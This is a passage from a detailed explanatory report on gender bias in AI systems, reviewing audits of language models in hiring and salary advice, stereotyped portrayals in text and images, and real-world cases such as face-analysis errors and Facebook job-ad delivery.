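GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the table from 2023 and the only one that favoured men. The effect of a gap depends on how selective the model is. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone, rejecting about 10% of the women and 8% of the men. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The ratio of those two rates is 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the American four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku is the only one of the 13 models that would fail the rule, and men would be the disadvantaged group.

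Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models. A single older model is limited evidence for that, especially as other audits found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and title to signal a woman or a man from one of four ethnic groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then scored every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

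The models generally gave women moderately higher scores. With GPT-3.5, the preference for women persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts or moved the school district to another state. It also persisted when they told the model to follow official American guidelines against discrimination.

*JobFair*, a 2024 framework for testing hiring bias, also found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested (healthcare, finance and construction). *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, reports this result and itself found a preference for women in Japanese applications.

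The audits may conflict because they used different versions of GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. The jobs and questions also differed. So most models since 2024 fairly clearly lean towards women in this kind of test, but it is much less clear that earlier models leaned towards men.

### Choosing between two applicants

Models seem to favour women more when they have to choose between two applicants. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Rozado asked each model to pick the better candidate, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time.

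Every model significantly favoured women. The combined results showed a preference for women in every profession, and it was significant in all but carpentry. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised women's share of the selections to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label went to the man, the models chose women and men equally often.

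The gap almost disappeared when the models rated each CV separately on a scale of 1 to 10. Women's average score was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. This is probably because a forced choice magnifies slight preferences. If two CVs both deserve an 8, a model that rates them separately can give both an 8, but a model that has to choose one may use the name to break the tie.

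The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured it significantly. Rozado's design cancels this out because each name appears once in each position.

Rozado extended the test beyond hiring in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. Twenty models chose between a woman and a man in 24 situations. In the 12 where being chosen was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, they chose the woman 56.4% of the time. In the 12 where it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose her 48.7% of the time. If the models generally preferred women, they should have chosen men in the bad situations about as often as they chose women in the good ones, but they did not.

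### Salaries

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 120 anonymised résumés. The researchers asked each model separately how qualified the candidate was, whether it would hire them, and what it would pay them. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they usually rated her as more qualified, but five of the seven offered women less money on average.

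The overall pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, which the model Mistral produced on consulting résumés when prompted to evaluate candidates in "a fair and unbiased way".

Gerszberg and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined that sentence with an instruction to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. The other asked the model for its reasons. Neither reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

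The test of these remedies was rather crude, though. Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias by how statistically certain they were that a gap existed, rather than by its size. With thousands of answers, a remedy could halve the gap and this measure would barely change, because they could still be almost certain that a gap existed.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found higher salary estimates for men. They gave 2,484 anonymised résumés female and male identities and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

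However, the two versions of each résumé differed in more than the name. Women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and men's contained words such as "decisive", because people often describe women and men that way. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés with four of the models, in which they varied the identity and the wording separately:

- With the wording held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter (by $911 to $1,208). They raised it in only one model when it acted as the senior expert.
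- With the identity held fixed, the "male" wording raised the salary in all eight cases.

So a good part of the original gap came from a preference for certain words, which a woman could also use. In the four cases where the identity had a significant effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

### Advice to applicants

Applicants also use language models to prepare for pay negotiations. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models what salary a person should request before an interview, varying the person's identity for junior and senior jobs in five fields, all in Denver. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, bias was most pronounced in this task and negligible when the models answered benchmark questions.

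*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested newer models on a larger scale. The researchers sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models, changing only the applicant's name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, $1,594.

The models also ranked 25 employment terms by how hard the applicant should push for them. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The prompts did not mention children or preferences. The rankings closely followed what 500 American adults associated with the roles of caregiver and breadwinner.

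A defender of the models could argue that this is useful personalisation, because women may on average care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that it applies a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own wishes. The defence is weaker for salary targets, since few applicants of either sex would prefer to be paid less. But the experiment did not test whether people follow the advice, and a woman who ignores it loses nothing.

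### Job advertisements

The strongest evidence of bias against women comes from a test that used no résumés. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed six small open-source models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to choose which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X".

Most of the models favoured men, but the share of jobs for which they chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41%.

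Most models also chose women for the jobs that paid less. To compare the models fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff so that the model chose women half the time. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women then paid about 9% less than those for which it chose men. For Ministral, the difference was about 57%. Llama 3, an older version of Llama 3.1, chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

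Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when the advertisement mentioned empathy, typing or flexible hours, and the man when it mentioned supervision, advanced coding or night shifts. Individual words in the advertisements explained nearly half of the variation in the model's choices. In about 2% of the advertisements, employers openly asked for a man or a woman, and the models usually chose an applicant of that gender.

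According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, Sivakaminathan and Musi found that job descriptions in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it screened candidates' résumés.

### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can lean in different directions on different tasks. Four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested also appear in other audits:

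| Model | Yes-or-no decision on a résumé (Gao and colleagues) | Another task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slightly favours women | Chooses "Mr. X" for 59% of job advertisements (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Slightly favours women | Advises men to ask for more (Born and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | Advises men to ask for more (Born and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant gap | Advises men to ask for more (Born and colleagues) |

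One reason may be how much information the model has about the applicant. "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" have no work history, so the model has little to use except stereotypes about the job. A résumé gives it other information. The results for salaries may differ from those for hiring because a salary figure is partly a prediction. If women earn less than men in the training data, a model that predicts well will give women lower figures, even if it is also slightly more likely to recommend hiring them. None of these audits tested either explanation.

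The instructions a model receives can reverse which gender it favours. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to act as a disagreeable person, it chose the woman for only 11% of jobs. When they told it to be very open to new experiences, it chose her for over 95%. According to Keita and colleagues, though, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias failed once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of women and Black candidates.

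The occupation also has some effect. In Rozado's first study, the models chose women more often in professions where more women work (a correlation of 0.48). The models did not favour men in any of the 70 professions, but an audit of nurses would probably show a larger preference for women than an audit of carpenters.

### What an average can hide

A model can favour neither sex on average and still change its answer when the name changes. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but it gave the woman and the man different answers in 3,422 of the 48,048 pairs, or about 7%. It advanced only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684. Gemma 4 slightly favoured women, but gave different answers in only 2% of pairs. An applicant might reasonably prefer to be judged by Gemma 4, although GPT-5.4-mini looks fairer on average.

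Opposite biases in different occupations can also cancel out. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o slightly favoured men's names on résumés for IT jobs and women's names on résumés for human resources. *JobFair* distinguishes level bias, a difference in average results, from spread bias, a difference in how much the results vary. If women and men have the same average score but men's scores vary more, a company that interviews only the top few per cent will probably interview more men.

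Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for rare but large effects in résumé summaries, which a recruiter might read instead of the résumés themselves. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries for applicants whose names each signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well they suited the job.

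On average, the name hardly changed the summaries' length, tone or factual content, but it occasionally changed the fourth sentence a great deal. For one chief executive application, Llama described the applicant as able to "direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but listed "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier that rates how active and self-directed a description sounds, from 0 to 1, gave the first version 0.08 and the second 0.90.

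Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10. When the models scored the original résumés, the scores for the eight versions of an application differed by 2 points or more in 5% and 8% of cases. When the models were given only the fourth sentence of a summary, those shares rose to 14% and 21%. No race or gender consistently gained or lost, so a comparison of group averages would not have revealed these differences.

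Much of this was general instability. Of the cases where changing the name had an extreme effect, 72% to 88% also varied unusually widely when the researchers ran the same name twice. An employer could therefore find most of these cases by running each application twice, then have a person review those with different results.

### What might explain the preference for women?

The most common theory is that the training text favours men, but developers tune the model so strongly against sexism that it ends up favouring women. Gao and colleagues think their results fit this theory, and Gerszberg and colleagues suggest something similar, but neither group tested it. Rozado does not settle on a cause.

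The best test of this theory is the comparison by Wang, Shen and Thaler, discussed earlier, of ten models before and after tuning. Tuning greatly increased women's advantage, which supports the part of the theory that says tuning shifts models towards women. But if tuning had overcorrected a bias towards men, the untuned models should have favoured men, and they already selected women about 3% more often.

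Overcorrection also does not easily explain the results for pay. A model tuned to favour women in general should suggest higher salaries for them as well. Developers may have concentrated on obvious discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman, and focused less on salary estimates. This is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. Born and colleagues could not tell whether the gap in their study came from the training text, the tuning or something else.

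Stereotypes about occupations are another possible explanation. They can explain why Rozado's models chose women more often in professions with more women, but not why the models also favoured women in nearly all the others. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, the bias that *JobFair* measured stayed much the same when the researchers changed the content of the résumés, which suggests that the models gave women a fairly constant bonus, whatever their work history.

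Rozado found that larger models were not consistently less biased than smaller ones, and that models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than the others. These results count against explaining the bias by small model size or a lack of reasoning.

### From simulations to real hiring

None of these audits covered an employer's actual use of a language model in hiring. Employers often buy screening software from a vendor, which may give the model its own instructions, combine it with other programs, or hide applicants' names. A recruiter may also overrule the ranking or never look below the top ten. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large vendor of such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against women, among others. None of the audits tested Workday's product, so they can't settle that dispute.

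Rozado had language models write the CVs, and most of the simulated applicants for each job were also unusually close in quality. A name can easily determine the choice between two nearly identical CVs, but it might matter much less if one applicant is clearly better. Finalists for a real job are often similar, as Rozado points out, but most screening happens earlier, when applicants vary more.

Swapping names also does not test the effect of other differences between women's and men's applications, and hiding names does not remove those differences. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues to gender from the teachers' applications, the rates at which GPT-3.5 selected women and men changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' gender quite accurately from what remained.

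The findings may also go out of date quickly because companies often update their models. The newest model in any of these audits came out in April 2026. Most of the audits used American names and job markets, and almost all used English, so the results may not hold for European employers.

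## How do AI systems portray women and men?

AI systems can stereotype women and men in text, images and translations. The most widely quoted figures come from language models that are several years old. Some of the strongest evidence concerns age. When ChatGPT invented job applicants, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, although women and men in the American workforce do not clearly differ in age. People also apply their own stereotypes to AI and may treat an assistant differently if it looks like a woman.

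### UNESCO's study of 2024

In March 2024 UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, published *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, a study of gender bias in language models. The models included OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2, according to *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024), an announcement by IRCAI, the research centre that worked on the study.

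The researchers tested which words the models associated with women and men. UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* reports that the models linked women with "home", "family" and "children". The researchers also had the models complete sentences that began with a person's gender. About 20% of the completions were sexist or misogynistic, according to Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI*, and some portrayed women as sex objects or as their husbands' property.

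NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was less biased than the other two models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers routinely tuned language models on human preferences, so its answers mostly reflect what it learned from ordinary web pages.

### UN Women's figures of 2026

UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, repeated the word associations and the 20% figure in *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, shortly before two UN meetings on AI in Geneva in July 2026, but didn't name any models. Both findings seem to come from UNESCO's study, which covered models from 2023 or earlier. Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* presented them as findings about the models behind "tools like ChatGPT and Gemini". Gemini is not among the models that UNESCO's research centre listed, and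 OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT several times since.

The word associations are also weaker evidence than they seem. UN Women's list, which has "business", "executive", "salary" and "career" for men, closely matches the words in the Implicit Association Test, so the researchers probably chose them in advance. This kind of test can show that a model links "family" more strongly with women than with men, but not that it would describe a particular woman as a housewife.

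UN Women also reported that 44% of 133 AI systems "demonstrated gender bias". This figure is at least two years old. It appears in UN Women's *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality* (2024), which attributes it to a research centre at Berkeley's business school. The centre appears to have collected known cases of biased AI. If so, 44% is the share of those cases that involved gender, and it can't be used to estimate how many AI systems are biased.

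The consultancy LLYC's *Illusion of Equality* (2026) examines the advice that AI models give to young people on subjects such as relationships, self-esteem and careers. It found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Llama called young women "fragile", encouraged them to seek other people's approval and steered them towards traditional roles, according to the OECD's *AI Language Models Reinforce Gender Stereotypes and Inequality Among Young Women* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

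These results warrant some caution, because an AI system that calls someone fragile might be responding to what that person wrote rather than to their gender. A name-swap audit, which sends identical messages under girls' and boys' names, would test this better.

### Younger women, more experienced men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because it can be checked against census records, whereas it is difficult to establish how "nurturing" women are. According to the US census, the ages of women and men in the workforce have not clearly differed since 2009. Over the past decade, occupations with more women have not had younger workers either.

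The researchers analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the largest part of the study, they searched Google Images for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "banker", and had people judge the sex and age of the faces. Women looked younger than men by about a third of an age group, on a scale with groups such as 25–34 and 35–54. Some of the other sources allow a comparison in years:

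| Source | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | 5.4 years |
| Faces from across the web (ages estimated by software) | 5.1 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | 3.3 years |
| Applicants invented by ChatGPT | 1.6 years |
| American workforce | No clear difference |

The celebrity figures are the least surprising. If film studios prefer young actresses, IMDb accurately shows who is famous, and the bias comes from the studios. Google's pictures of ordinary occupations are harder to defend. In the census, women were older than men in the production and service industries in every year examined, but in Google's pictures for those industries, the men were older.

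Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is greatest for occupations with high status and earnings. The correlations are statistically significant but very weak. Earnings had a correlation of 0.11 with the chance that men looked older, so differences in earnings explain about 1% of the variation in that chance (0.11²).

The same pattern appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. The categories ranged from "intern" to "chairman of the board". Eight other language models gave similar results.

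To test a newer model, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés in June 2024. They asked for 20 résumés for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names (16 women's and 16 men's), or 34,560 in all. They matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, so the result should not be due to the women's names sounding younger.

The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men in the same occupation. They had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, the age gap was still 1.3 years.

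ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest. But among young applicants, women scored higher than men, which fits the preference for women that many hiring audits have found.

The effects on scores were small. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more for a man than for a woman, so 30 extra years would add about 1.2 points more. The 1.6-year age gap by itself would change a score by roughly a tenth of a point. Even that small a change could affect a ranking, because the scores clustered near the top of the scale.

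A woman who asks ChatGPT to write her résumé normally supplies her own dates, so invented dates may not affect her. The bias matters more when a model invents people, for example in a textbook exercise, an advertising campaign or training data for another model.

Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT amplifies the bias, which is true when its résumés are compared with the workforce. But the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT exaggerates what it learned from the internet, because its age gap was smaller than most of the gaps in the photographs.

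### Generated pictures

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so a gender imbalance in online photographs can easily carry over into the pictures it makes. To compare its output with labour statistics, a researcher has to request many pictures of each occupation and count the women and men. If 90% of nurses in a country are women and a generator draws 100 nurses, all of them women, it overstates the share of women by only 10 percentage points but shows no male nurses.

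An image generator that always draws the most typical nurse will always draw a woman. To match the labour statistics, it would have to draw a man for one request in ten, chosen at random, which might puzzle the person who made that request.

The comparison also depends on which country's statistics the researcher uses. The proportion of women among doctors or engineers differs between countries, and a user who asks for "an engineer" rarely specifies a country. A generator that matched American figures exactly could be inaccurate for much of Europe.

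Counting women and men also doesn't show how the pictures portray them. A generator could draw as many women as men as doctors and still make all the women 25 and all the men 50. Developers can instruct a generator to vary the people it draws, although Google's Gemini varied them too much in 2024 (see "Can gender bias be removed?").

Generated pictures may reach the public without much checking. UN Women reports that 88% of advertising and media agencies in the United Kingdom use generative AI, and that only 51% of marketers have a person test AI-generated advertising before release.

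### Translation

The Finnish sentence "Hän on lääkäri" can mean "She is a doctor" or "He is a doctor". English normally requires one pronoun or the other, so a translation program has to guess unless the surrounding text reveals the person's sex. Estonian and Hungarian have the same kind of pronoun. Translating "doctor" from English into German raises a similar problem, because German has separate words for a male doctor ("Arzt") and a female doctor ("Ärztin").

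As with the unclear photographs of cooks, a translation program makes the fewest errors if it always guesses the more likely sex. If 60% of the doctors in the texts people want translated are men, a program that always writes "he" will be wrong 40% of the time, and all of its errors will be about women.

An overall error rate hides any difference between errors for women and men, so a test of translation software should report the two rates separately. It should also distinguish cases where the text gives a clue to the person's sex from cases where it doesn't. If a sentence about a doctor is followed by one that mentions the doctor's husband, "she" is probably right. If the second sentence mentions the doctor's maiden name instead, a program that writes "he" has clearly made a mistake.

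When there is no clue to a person's gender, the program can avoid guessing by offering both the feminine and masculine versions or using "they". Offering both works well for a single sentence but would be tiresome throughout a novel. "They" can be confusing if other people appear in the same paragraph. A language model could also ask the user, who often knows the person's gender.

### Assistants with women's voices

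According to an editorial in The Manila Times (2026), UNESCO criticised the female voices of Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana in 2019, saying that they reinforced a social reality in which most secretaries and personal assistants are women. The worry is that people who hear a woman's voice from assistants that carry out commands without objection will come to associate women with serving others.

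This bias comes from the company's choice of voice, not from training data, so the company can change the voice or let users choose one without retraining anything. It is harder to stop users from assigning a gender themselves. People typically perceive ChatGPT as male, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, but this can reverse when someone emphasises abilities considered feminine, such as emotional support.

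### When the users are biased

In a study published in 2026 in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, researchers at the University of Limerick tested how people treat AI assistants that look like women or men. According to *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), 189 people worked with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office. The assistants appeared as a text chatbot, a desktop robot without a face, or a human figure, which was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. The participants then divided real money between themselves and the assistant.

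Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan for the same work, and participants saw her as less human-like. *AI Gender Bias* (Bhutia, 2026) instead reports that Johan received 10.25% more, but 10.25% less for Johanna means slightly more than that for Johan, about 11.4%.

Johan and Johanna ran on the same software, so the bias was in the users rather than the model. Better training data would not have reduced it, and an audit comparing the two assistants' answers would have found no difference. The designers still have some responsibility, because they decide whether to give an assistant a gender.

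Leaving out the gender may cost companies money, however. Participants trusted the human-like assistants more than the chatbot and the robot, and paid them more. Yet they said they preferred AI that was clearly not human and that its gender didn't matter to them. A company that relied on a survey of its users would have missed both effects.

The experiment provides limited evidence about pay. An AI assistant has no use for money, and participants kept what they did not give away, so the payments may reflect generosity more than the perceived value of the work. Because the experiment used only one male and one female character, something other than gender, such as a more appealing face, might also explain part of the gap.

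Other experiments suggest that people do not simply prefer male assistants. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi et al. (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. They described each partner as a human or an AI and added a gender label, such as male, female or non-binary. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female, and distrusted those labelled male, more than they did humans with the same labels. Both tendencies reduce cooperation, so a male label was not clearly an advantage.

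Trinity College Dublin's summary of that research also says people generally perceive female bots as more human-like than male ones. The Limerick researchers found the opposite, perhaps because of the office setting or how their two characters looked. In another experiment, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, assigned teams of three to a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of no specified gender. They found that people's gender bias extended to the AI managers.

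If a company tunes its model on users' ratings, and users rate the same answer lower when it comes from a female character, the model may learn their bias and behave differently when it plays a woman. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

### Is an accurate portrayal biased?

If 90% of nurses are women and a language model makes 90% of the nurses in its stories women, the model portrays the sexes differently but accurately. This is gender bias in the descriptive sense, but it is less obvious that anyone should correct it.

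C-Fam, a conservative American advocacy group, objected to UN Women's warning, arguing that language models learn from human writing and so are "arguably only reflecting reality", which it said UN Women wants to rewrite. UN Women's adviser Jayathma Wickramanayake also traced the bias to people, saying that the models "pulled it from us". The two organisations disagree about what developers should do about it.

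C-Fam's argument is strongest for the share of women in an occupation. Stories in which half the nurses are men would mislead a reader who wants to know who works as a nurse today. The argument is much weaker for UNESCO's sentence completions, since a sentence describing women as their husbands' property reports no fact about current employment.

A model that reflects human writing also does not necessarily reflect reality. The age findings show this fairly clearly, because language models associated male roles with older age even though census data showed no correlation between an occupation's share of women and the age of its workers. People write about and photograph whatever interests them, and a model trained on the results will reproduce their selection.

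It is not always clear what an accurate text would look like. Researchers at the University of Delaware point out that counting gendered words would make an article about a men's football team look sexist. They instead compared language models' articles with those of news outlets known for careful reporting. This baseline is more sensible, but it assumes that the news outlets portray women fairly.

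Fiction has no correct proportion of women and men. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about a nurse sees only one nurse, and the 90% figure appears only across thousands of stories, more than any one reader sees. Someone writing a careers guide might reasonably want more male nurses than there are now, while someone illustrating a report on hospital staffing would want the real proportion. A model can meet both needs if it knows what the text or image is for.

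### Effects on readers and viewers

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether pictures change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 459 Americans to two groups. The first group searched Google Images for an occupation, uploaded a picture of someone doing it and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making their estimates. Each participant did this for 22 occupations.

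Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the age of people in the occupation to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did, while those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher.

Guilbeault and colleagues assigned the groups at random, but participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of librarians as young women might have picked a picture of a young woman. The researchers partly dealt with this by asking the control group which sex was more common in each occupation. Control participants guessed that people in occupations they associated with women were 2.15 years younger than people in occupations they associated with men. In the group that saw pictures, the gap was 0.84 years wider.

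The control group also gave a lower ideal hiring age for occupations they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58). This group saw only apples, guitars and the like, so the pictures in the experiment can't have caused this. It might reflect years of exposure to similar pictures, or the fact that some jobs people associate with men require long experience.

The pictures had a real but modest measured effect, and participants gave their estimates immediately after seeing them. The experiment also used Google search results rather than AI-generated pictures, which people might trust less or not recognise as artificial.

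There is less evidence about the effects of text. The OECD's database entry on LLYC's study describes the models' advice as having "directly led to harm", but the findings it summarises are about what the models wrote. To find out whether the advice harms young women, researchers would have to compare women who received it with women who did not.

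## Where have systems in use treated women and men differently?

In 2018, commercial face-analysis software made far more errors about women than about men, and Facebook has shown some job advertisements almost entirely to one sex. Other well-known cases are less clear. A regulator that investigated the Apple Card found no unlawful discrimination, and an Austrian scoring system that openly lowered women's scores may have given some of them more help as a result. Unlike most simulated hiring audits, these cases involve real services or real people's records, but the evidence varies widely in quality.

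### Face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as female or male. The usual collections of test photographs were poorly suited to comparing groups, since 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. The researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs made these errors:

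| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

When the photograph showed a darker-skinned woman, two of the programs were not very far from random guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time. This was not apparent from their overall error rates of about 10% and 12%. The effect of skin type also depended on sex. Face++ was equally accurate for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was nearly six times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned women.

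The companies soon released better versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. IBM had reported about 3.5% from its own test, which used similar photographs but different settings. The new study also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which was in the first study. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. These rates were about as high as the other companies' had been, which suggests that the first study prompted the improvement.

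Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising an individual, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its software. The first point is correct, but recognition software had a gender gap too. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that they generally mistook one woman for another more often than one man for another. Error rates varied more between people from different parts of the world than between women and men.

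All these figures are now old, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that infers gender from faces. The studies also measured errors, not their effects on people, which might range from being kept out of a locker room to being shown the wrong advertisement.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by advertising real jobs without specifying the sex of the audience, then checking the figures available to any advertiser on how many women and men each advertisement reached. In its British test in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. KVIA, an American television station, reports that the group found similar biases in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa.

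The German organisation AlgorithmWatch had obtained similar results in 2020. Facebook showed its advertisement for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and its advertisement for childcare workers to 6,456 women and 258 men. Rewording the truck advertisement to address both sexes made only a limited difference. When it carried a picture of a truck, women were still 22% of the audience. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Facebook's algorithm relied mainly on the pictures.

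These gaps are much larger than the one Lambrecht and Tucker found for science careers, and price is less likely to explain them. If advertisements cost more to show to women, those for every job should reach more men, but the ones for childcare reached mostly women. More plausibly, Facebook uses sex, or proxies for it, to predict who will click on each advertisement, though the delivery figures alone can't confirm this.

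Two European equality bodies have ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, brought the first case with Global Witness, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the Institute's finding that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women.

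The Dutch institute did not need to know how the algorithm worked. As KVIA reports, it ruled against Meta because the company had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and it said that Meta must revise the algorithm. (The section "What does European law now require?" explains when the burden of proof shifts in this way.)

Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French case, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, ruled on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. It gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures, Kumararajah reports in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*.

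Meta rejected the French decision in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither equality body's decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, so the complainants might have to go to court to force a change. Meta had earlier told CNN that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. That does not address the complaint, because Global Witness had asked for an audience of both sexes and Facebook itself chose whom to show the advertisements to.

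The harm affects both sexes, since a man who would like to work in a nursery is as unlikely to see the advertisement as a woman who would like to repair cars. How much harm is done also depends on where else employers advertise, because someone who would have found the same job on another website has lost very little.

### Case notes in social care

Social workers in England have begun to use language models to summarise long case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender. Rickman took real notes about 617 older people from a London council and made a copy of each set with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions several times, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries.

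The results depended on the model:

- Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of Rickman's measures.
- Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. It used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often about men, and tended to play down women's needs.
- Two older models, BART and T5, showed some differences, but smaller ones.

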